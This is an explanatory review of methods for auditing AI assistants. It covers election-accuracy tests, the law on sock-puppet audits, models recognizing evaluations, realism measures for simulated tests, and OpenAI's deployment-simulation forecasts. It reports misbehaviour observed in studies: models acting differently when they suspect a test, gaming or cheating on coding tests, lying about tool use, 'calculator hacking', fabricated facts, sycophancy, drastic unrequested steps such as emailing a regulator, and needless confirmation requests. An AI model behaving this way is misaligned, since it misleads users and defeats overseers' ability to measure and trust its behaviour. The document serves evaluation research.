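In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts tested five models on common voter questions. They rated half of the answers inaccurate, the organizers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. The report by the AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned that many small errors could frustrate voters until they gave up. But the testers used developer interfaces, and a Meta spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror a person's usual experience with a chatbot.

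The organizers conceded that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots, but pointed out that chatbots and other AI services are built on them. The test was informative about apps that offer voters Meta's model without further safeguards, but it was much weaker evidence about Meta's own chatbot, especially since the testers reached the model through an outside hosting service.

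The argument came up again before the 2026 midterms, when *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented interim results from a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of these answers that were wrong or outdated was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

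NPR reported in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because voting rules change and a model's training data go out of date. Through the API, Claude can search the web only if the developer turns on web search. In a test Anthropic published earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95%. These figures don't measure accuracy, and searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

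Some arithmetic shows how much the API would have to explain. Let *a* be the share of Claude's answers that came through the API, *e*₁ their error rate, and *e*₂ the error rate on the website. Then

*a e*₁ + (1 − *a*) *e*₂ = 1/3

If Claude's website was as accurate as ChatGPT (*e*₂ = 1/10), the API can account for the whole gap between Claude and ChatGPT only if it supplied at least about 26% of Claude's answers. At that minimum, all of the API's answers would have had to be wrong. If the API supplied half of Claude's answers, 57% of those would have had to be wrong. Gardner does not report what share came through the API.

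Publishing it would help, as would a paired test that puts each question to the API and the website on the same day and has people grade the answers without knowing which is which. Anthropic could also grade answers that real users received, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's sample and its grading. About 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app are about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

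Tests of consumer products can also disagree. States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and none in January and February 2026, while the nonprofit's October test found that one in ten was wrong or outdated. The two groups asked different questions, covered different states and had different standards for an error, so these results don't necessarily mean that ChatGPT got worse. Neither result shows how an assistant answers a user whose stored memories include an old address or a belief that the last election was stolen.

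### What the law allows

Terms of service are a contract, so a company can ban an auditor who breaks them, and it may be able to sue. American researchers also used to worry about criminal prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. The law makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer, and prosecutors had sometimes argued that breaking a website's terms was enough.

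In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who led the paper that proposed sock-puppet audits, and other researchers sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer needed protection from prosecution. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether a contract can set the limits of authorized access. Neither decision prevents a company from closing an auditor's accounts.

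The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, gives researchers some positive rights. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, which, as Meßmer and Degeling explain, are those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services:

- Under paragraph 4, researchers whom a national regulator has approved can request data that is not public. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.
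- Under paragraph 12, researchers who meet certain conditions can have access to data that is publicly accessible on the service, without prior approval from a regulator.

Both are limited to research on systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* relies on paragraph 12 and argues that it permits the study to break TikTok's terms. This is a reasonable reading, but the paragraph gives access to public data and does not mention invented accounts. The European Commission does enforce the paragraph, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. However, a legal right to collect data doesn't prevent a platform from closing test accounts, and TikTok banned the study's bots.

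Whether Article 40 covers an assistant depends on the service. The Commission designated Google Search as a very large search engine in 2023, so there is a good case that Article 40 covers the AI summaries in its results. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. That is enough for designation, but the duties start only after the Commission formally designates a service. An auditor should check the Commission's public list for the exact product, since a designation of ChatGPT's search feature might not extend to the rest of ChatGPT.

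Even then, paragraph 12 would be of little use for studying an assistant, because it covers public data such as TikTok posts, and a reply that draws on one person's memories is not public. Paragraph 4 looks more promising. It could in principle cover records of how an assistant uses memory or which accounts the company has flagged, if a regulator agrees that researchers need them to study a systemic risk.

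### Checks after an audit

The TikTok team found three-quarters of its bans only because it checked the accounts again after the audit. An auditor should record the status of every account at the end of the audit and again some weeks later, and report the bans for each condition. An even spread suggests that bans did not cause the difference between conditions, but if they are concentrated in one condition, they may have.

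If accounts dropped out, the auditor can calculate how much this might matter. Suppose a share *r* of the accounts is missing, and a share *m* of the remaining ones saw a certain kind of content. If all the accounts had run normally, the true share would lie between

(1 − *r*) *m* and (1 − *r*) *m* + *r*

If a fifth of the accounts are missing and 30% of the rest are affected, the share of all accounts affected is between 24% and 44%. If a difference between two groups remains when the auditor assumes the worst about the missing accounts, bans alone can't have caused it.

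A data request can show whether the company recorded what the puppet did. The auditor should compare the returned data with the puppet's own log, separately for each kind of action, and do the same for a few ordinary accounts. Without ordinary accounts, the TikTok team might have mistaken a problem with the website for detection of its puppets. For an assistant, the records to check are the conversations, the saved memories and, where the product displays it, the name of the model that answered. ChatGPT's exports no longer include memories, so auditors have to rely on the memory summary and on test questions about planted facts.

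Bots also affect other people, so the TikTok team used few accounts, concentrated on popular videos where an extra view hardly matters, and afterward undid whatever actions it could. After collecting data, an auditor can give the company a list of the test accounts and ask whether and when it flagged any of them. The auditor can then compare each flagged account's results before and after the flag. If the company says it flagged none, outsiders can't confirm this without access to its logs.

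## Models that recognize a test

Even if a company doesn't notice an auditor's accounts, the model may detect from the conversation that the user is simulated. In that case the company bans no accounts, and a later data request would show nothing unusual. The company still applies its normal rule, *A*, but the model may be responding to memories and messages unlike those of real users.

Evaluation awareness raises three separate questions: can the model tell that it is in a test, does it say so, and does it behave differently as a result? Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *r*₁ of an audit's conversations and a share *r*₀ of comparable conversations with real users, and that suspicion changes the average outcome by δ. The audit's error is then

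(*r*₁ − *r*₀) δ

If a model suspects a test in 40% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones, and suspicion lowers its rate of sycophantic answers by 20 percentage points, the audit understates sycophancy by 7 points. Suspicion causes no error if it doesn't change the model's behavior, even when the test is obvious, or if it is equally common in real and simulated conversations.

### Asking a model to classify transcripts

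The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell is to show it a transcript and ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use:

1. They followed each transcript with a question, such as whether the likely motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance.
2. They repeated this with up to five questions. The share of answers that pointed to an evaluation became the transcript's score.
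3. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Whether a model calls a transcript an evaluation depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 identified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as evaluations about nine times in ten when asked where they came from, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. The researchers therefore chose the best questions for each model separately.

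The assistant's side of a transcript also affects its score. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the assistant's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. An auditor who compared simulated conversations with one assistant to real conversations with another could mistake a difference between the assistants for a difference between simulated and real users.

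Li and colleagues treat this measure as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

### Looking for mentions of testing

Researchers can also scan a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being in a test. In a case study published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had four models work as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, after which the model often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5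 never mentioned testing, but the Institute could not read its reasoning.

The rate depends on the test as well as the model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of only 10% to 15% for Sonnet 4.5 in a different set of audits.

A model can often recognize tests but rarely mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked after the interaction, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Both models are older than the assistants in use in late 2026, so current rates may differ.

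A model's internal activity might reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. However, such a classifier may respond to the prompt's format rather than to awareness of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises this concern about apparent awareness in general.

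To check these methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The sign let them observe the model's recognition independently. They tried three ways of reading the model's internals, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but on only 5% from HarmBench, a safety test. The model was therefore mostly recognizing exam questions, which should be an easy case for these methods.

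It is unclear how often models recognize a test without mentioning it. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* studied models trained to write code slightly differently in tests, and found that by default they nearly always mentioned the test when they recognized it. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, studied similar models and found that a difference in coding style remained in responses with no detectable mention of testing. The difference was 7 percentage points for one model and 65 for another. Researchers had trained all of these models to react to tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary assistants do.

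### The realism win rate

A third measure compares transcripts in pairs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used it on audits by Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of any software that the tested model runs. The measure works as follows:

1. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one real transcript.
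2. It ranks them by how likely each is to come from a real user.
3. The researchers repeat this with each of 25 or 30 real transcripts.
4. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic.

A judge that can't tell audit transcripts from real ones would give a rate of about 50%. But some real transcripts score well below 50% against other real ones, especially when the user asked for something harmful. Auditors should therefore compare transcripts that involve a harmful request with real transcripts that involve the same kind of request.

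Giving the simulator real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work from raised the win rate of Petri's coding audits from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge also flagged the audits as "too clean" much less often.

Win rates from different judges aren't comparable. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each tested model judged its own audits. The same method produced all the audits, but the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Newer models may recognize tests that current models don't.

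### Cues from the task and the environment

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Task cues come from what the user asks for, such as help making another model less likely to resist shutdown. Environment cues come from how the test simulates everything else, including the user's messages and the output of tools.

To separate them, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarized each task, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulated environment, where they also ran the sabotage scenarios. Because the tasks were the same, any difference between the real sessions and their re-creations had to come from the environment.

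The tested models could hardly tell the re-creations from the real sessions. Opus 4.5 did best, picking the simulated session in 62% of pairs, and most of the others did worse than chance. But all the models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were so high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

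Task cues may harm an audit less than environment cues, because a real user who made the same request would make the model just as suspicious. In the formula above, *r*₁ and *r*₀ would both be high. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions and chats as tests. A sock puppet that asks for dinner recipes gives few task cues, so any suspicion will mostly come from its writing style or stored history.

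### More realistic tests

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues published the most extensive attempt to make simulated tests more realistic. The simulator drafted four versions of each step. In each of two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticized every draft and the simulator revised it. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. The table shows the realism win rate before and after this process, and how a score for concerning behavior changed.

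| Tested model | Standard audit | With revision | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Even after revision, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the real transcript as more realistic over 90% of the time. The researchers also ran the tested model inside real coding software instead of an imitation. This raised the test transcript's win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for the other four models tested.

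They then repeated the Institute's check with tasks from 50 real coding sessions. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the Institute's near-chance result for older models may not hold for newer ones.

The revisions also changed the content of the tests, so the changes in concerning behavior don't isolate the effect of recognition. Harmful requests became less blatant and built up more gradually. GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps in the standard audits, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic versions no longer created the situations that led to those steps. The two Claude models more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, so a blunter test would have understated their sycophancy.

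Another way to make a test realistic is to continue a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In a sample of 90 audits, the win rate was 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch. In all 900 audits, the tested model never stated that it was in a test, and it seemed unsure in five. OpenAI has also found little awareness of being tested in tests based on replayed conversations.

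The 42% is limited evidence that the simulated endings were convincing, because the judge also read the real openings. A long real opening could hide a few unconvincing messages. The low rate of mentions is better evidence that the continuations rarely aroused suspicion, although it misses any awareness the models didn't state.

### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

Most of this progress is in coding, where a simulator can copy real files and tools. Realism has been harder to improve in personal chats, which may contain only the user's words. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* gave Petri's simulator a tool that imitates real messages from WildChat. The win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the first message alone but didn't improve for whole conversations.

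The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of cases, down from 21% without it, but still flagged the conversations for harmful subjects and overly neat stories. It also flagged harmful subjects in real conversations, but rarely overly neat stories. More lifelike wording may therefore not help much if the simulated user's problem still follows too neat a story.

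How easily a simulated user can be detected also depends on whether the detector is a person or a model. In *SWE-Together* (2026), people who compared real and simulated users in coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A judge model in *MIMESIS* (2026) was correct about 89% of the time even with the hardest simulator to detect. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple trained classifier was correct at least 94% of the time for each of 20 simulators.

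The studies used different simulators and tasks, so the judges may not account for all of the difference. Spotting a simulated user is also harder for an assistant in the middle of a conversation than for any of these judges, because the assistant has no real user for comparison and nobody has told it to check.

### Whether behavior changes

There is good evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behavior. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) raised and lowered test awareness by adjusting models' internal activity, which changed their safety behavior. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, so an auditor can't assume that a model always behaves more safely when it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues also cite two experiments that added or removed reasoning about being in a test. This changed how often models took covert actions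 in one experiment, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in the other.

Other results suggest that recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. When Kissane and colleagues made their audits more realistic, Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating on coding tests did not change significantly. They caution that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and their audits may not have made the model that certain.

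*FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, tested three assistants with three simulated users, each played by a stronger model than the last. The assistants' sycophancy rates hardly changed: 38% to 42% for one, 67% to 72% for another and 57% to 64% for the third. This offers little reassurance, because stronger models are often no more convincing as users, and the study did not measure whether the assistants recognized the test. Another of the benchmark's scores rose steeply as the simulator got stronger.

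A simple check is to remove every conversation in which the model mentions testing and see whether the result changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how models reacted to hints in the user's message and hints in the output of a tool. Models mentioned testing in 2.7% of the user-message cases and 0.9% of the tool cases. Removing those cases reduced the difference between the two kinds of hint by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any model. The check misses cases where a model recognizes the test without saying so, and the conversations it removes may be unusual in other ways.

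### Memory as a cue

An assistant's memory could also reveal that a user is simulated if it is empty, reads like a tidy biography, or contradicts the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested any of these possibilities experimentally.

An empty memory is probably weak evidence of a test, since every new user has one and so do some established users. Contradictions may also be weak evidence, because many real users' memories have them. Those memories contain outdated plans, facts about fictional characters and possibly facts about a second person who shares the account.

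Many synthetic histories contain overly tidy biographies. These seem more likely to make a model suspect a test, because judges have objected to both coding audits and chats that were too neat.

An assistant that remembers earlier test questions could use them as a cue that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI agents playing different characters answered a series of test questions in one long conversation. They often recognized the test, and their suspicion grew as the conversation went on. One response described a "lightning round" of scenarios. The researchers then gave each question its own session, but that may not be enough for an assistant that remembers earlier sessions. An auditor might need a separate account for each question.

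Suspicion could also hide the effect of memory in an audit that compares accounts with and without it. Suppose that stored memories raise sycophancy by 10 points and that suspicion lowers it by 20 points. If the model suspects a test in 10% of conversations without memories and 40% of those where the memories form an over-tidy biography, the extra suspicion lowers average sycophancy by 6 points, and the audit finds an effect of only 4 points.

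In the closest existing experiment, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) explicitly told the model that wrote an agent's memories, or the one that acted on them, that it was in a test. One version of this cue reduced errors about what the user had authorized by 1.6 points on average, but the median effect was zero. For individual models, the effect ranged from about 4 points in one direction to nearly 10 in the other.

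A direct test would keep the question and any relevant memories the same, because relevant memories are supposed to affect the answer, and vary only the other memories. One version could use memories donated by a real person, another a tidied account of the same facts, and a third the same facts with a contradiction added. Researchers would record how often the model classifies each conversation as a test, how often it mentions testing, and whether its answer changes. If tidying the memories changed the answers but did not make the model more likely to classify the conversation as a test, the model would more likely be responding to the style of the memories than recognizing a simulated user.

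## Building tests from real conversations

Invented conversations tend to be too neat, so some researchers start from real ones. OpenAI has done this on the largest scale, using a method called deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The method takes the opening of a past ChatGPT conversation and has an unreleased model write the next reply, so the user's messages are real up to that reply.

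### Forecasting a release in five steps

1. The researchers sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply in a setup that resembles the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
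4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehavior. A grader model applies them to the new replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model, which shows how far off the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, lying about tools and encouraging emotional reliance.

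### How good the forecasts were

It is easiest to forecast whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, with difficult prompts on which earlier models failed. The real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

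OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

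Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their forecasts would beat this "no change" assumption. If *q* is the predicted rate and the graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score for each kind of misbehavior is

−[*K* ln *q* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *q*)] / *N*

and lower is better. Deployment simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds but not on average. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

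| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools and fabricating facts largely determine the average. Without fabricated facts, the average would favor the simulation, and without lying about tools, the simulation would look much worse. The lack of an overall gain is therefore weak evidence for or against the simulation.

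The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it includes only kinds for which the no-change assumption was off by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which kinds those will be.

The worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method for now.

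The researchers also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. The revised forecasts scored significantly better than the estimates from difficult prompts (*p* = 0.006), while the original forecasts did not (*p* = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the estimates from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage, but it remained significant (*p* = 0.047). Because they made the correction so late, the researchers don't treat this final result as confirmatory.

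The search for new misbehavior has succeeded once. The automated auditor, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release, even though the older model's conversations didn't contain it. But calculator hacking is fairly common, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Two sources of error

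A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Write *r*(X → Y) for the rate of misbehavior when model X replies to openings from conversations with model Y, and *r*(X) for model X's rate in real use. The error in the GPT-5.4 forecast then splits into two parts:

log [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4)] = log [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] + log [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

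In the last term, GPT-5.4 replays openings from its own conversations, so any difference from its real rate must come from the environment. In the term before it, the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the real product. They have since fixed that software.

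The 2.5 figure is also relevant to the feedback loop between users and assistants. A test with fixed histories can rank two assistants wrongly if one of them leads more people into bad conversations. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 has this weakness, and the comparison of old and new openings gives a rough idea of its size. The effect was modest for these 20 behaviors and two similar models, but it could be much larger after a major product change, such as a new memory system.

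OpenAI has kept using the method but has not always carried out the fifth step. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI said a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts was infeasible because the simulation software had changed too much. A replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations was still off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's staff.

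### Less suspicion of a test

Starting simulated conversations with real openings seems to prevent most of the problem of models recognizing a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. Many of the real conversations it misjudged involved schoolwork or users informally testing the model. In its private reasoning, it mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that, while the rates for traditional alignment tests ranged from 1.2% to 26.8%.

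In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model would see an older model's replies, and the mismatch in style could make it suspect a test. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring because GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations and mentioned being in a test at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Neither figure counts suspicion that the model doesn't express in its reasoning.

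### WildChat as a substitute

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the publication of their chats. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

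A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. WildChat is therefore good enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but a regulator couldn't use it to check whether a company had met a specific limit.

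The match was worst for misbehavior connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6 times across all eight types of misalignment, because six of the eight are the tool-related ones. But a large gap is plausible, since about 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are only a single greeting.

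Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge intent. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the tool in which a model plays the user. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the methods agree so closely. Petri's overall score may depend more on ordinary failures that both methods detect than on the rare, serious ones it looks for. The simulated twins in *PRISM-X* also ranked assistants much as people did.

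Other tests also use WildChat to judge realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 of its transcripts as examples of real chats, so a simulated user could score well by resembling people who used a free chatbot in 2023.

### A conversation without its memory

Williams and colleagues describe the replayed text as the user's and assistant's earlier messages. They don't mention memory or custom instructions, so a reader can't tell whether the new model received the information about the user that the old one had. Whether it did greatly affects what the method can show about personalization.

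Suppose someone with a nut allergy asks ChatGPT what to bake for a party. ChatGPT remembers the allergy, so the user doesn't mention it. If a test replays the conversation with a new model but leaves out the memory, the new model may suggest an almond cake, and a grader who sees only the conversation will find nothing wrong. Leaving out the memory can also make the new model look safer than it is, if the memory contains a false belief that would have led the model to give bad advice. And if ChatGPT had already written "since you can't eat nuts", the replay includes that part of the memory but not the rest.

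The audit should measure the average chance of a bad reply when the model has both the conversation's opening and the stored memory, but a replay without memory measures that chance when it has only the opening. Sampling more conversations doesn't close the gap. In the researchers' comparison, missing memory would count as environment error, along with every other flaw in the setup. OpenAI could isolate the effect of missing memory by replaying the same openings twice, once with the memory the account had that day and once without.

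That test would be most useful for emotional reliance, where the forecast was too low by a factor of three. A long history with a user and memory of what they have confided could plausibly affect this behavior, but the published results don't connect the error to memory.

Even a replay with the original memory would test a mixture of the old and new systems, because the old system chose what to save and the new one might have saved something else. The new model may also search past chats for something the old one never looked up, and the result of that search isn't in the record.

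OpenAI faced a similar problem with coding agents, whose commands depend on files that have since changed. The researchers had another model simulate the results of commands and gave it the original session, the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. The same approach might work for memory if the simulator could search a copy of the user's history.

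### The next message

Deployment simulation stops after one reply because the record doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new model. Suppose the old model recommended three restaurants and the user answered, "The second one, is it noisy?" If the new model recommends different restaurants, that message refers to the wrong place. If it asks about the user's budget instead, the message makes no sense. In the notation used for recommenders, the record contains an action drawn from π(*Z*), the user's response to the old reply, but the test needs one drawn from π(*Z*′), the response to the new reply. The counterfactual bots on YouTube had the same limitation.

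Errors like the restaurant one are easy to see. They are harder to notice when the old message still fits the new reply but the user would no longer have sent it. A user who wrote "Are you sure?" after a hesitant answer might have accepted a confident one, and a replay that kept the question would make the user seem more skeptical than they are.

Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Those estimates are rates per reply, so they don't show how many people end up with a false belief after 20 replies. For mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI also runs tests with simulated users who react to each answer. It designed these conversations to be difficult, so it warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. Williams and colleagues' method stops after one reply, so neither of OpenAI's methods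 estimates how often errors occur in long, ordinary conversations.

### Where to get real conversations

An auditor can try to get access to company logs, use a public collection, or ask people to donate their chat exports. The table compares the logs used in OpenAI's study, the public WildChat collection, and the exports that Karnam and colleagues collected from 300 people.

| | Company logs | WildChat | Donated exports |
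|---|---|---|---|
| Who is missing | People who don't allow OpenAI to train on their chats; business accounts | People who want an ordinary private account | Light users; people unwilling to share their history |
| What is missing | Temporary chats; conversations with files | Connected apps; most long-term use | Profile details; whatever the donor deleted |
| Consent | General permission to use chats for improving models | Specific consent to publication | Specific consent to the research |
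| Who can read the chats | The company | Anyone | The research team |
| Memory | The company holds it, but the study doesn't mention it | None | Older saved memories only, for ChatGPT |

Company logs are by far the most representative source, but they leave out conversations that matter for a study of memory. They exclude temporary chats, which some people presumably choose because they don't want the assistant to remember a subject. They also exclude chats with uploaded documents, such as a medical report or a letter from a landlord.

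WildChat's users knew in advance that strangers might read their messages. Karnam and colleagues argue that this could have changed what the users wrote, whereas people who donated their chats had written them before hearing of the research.

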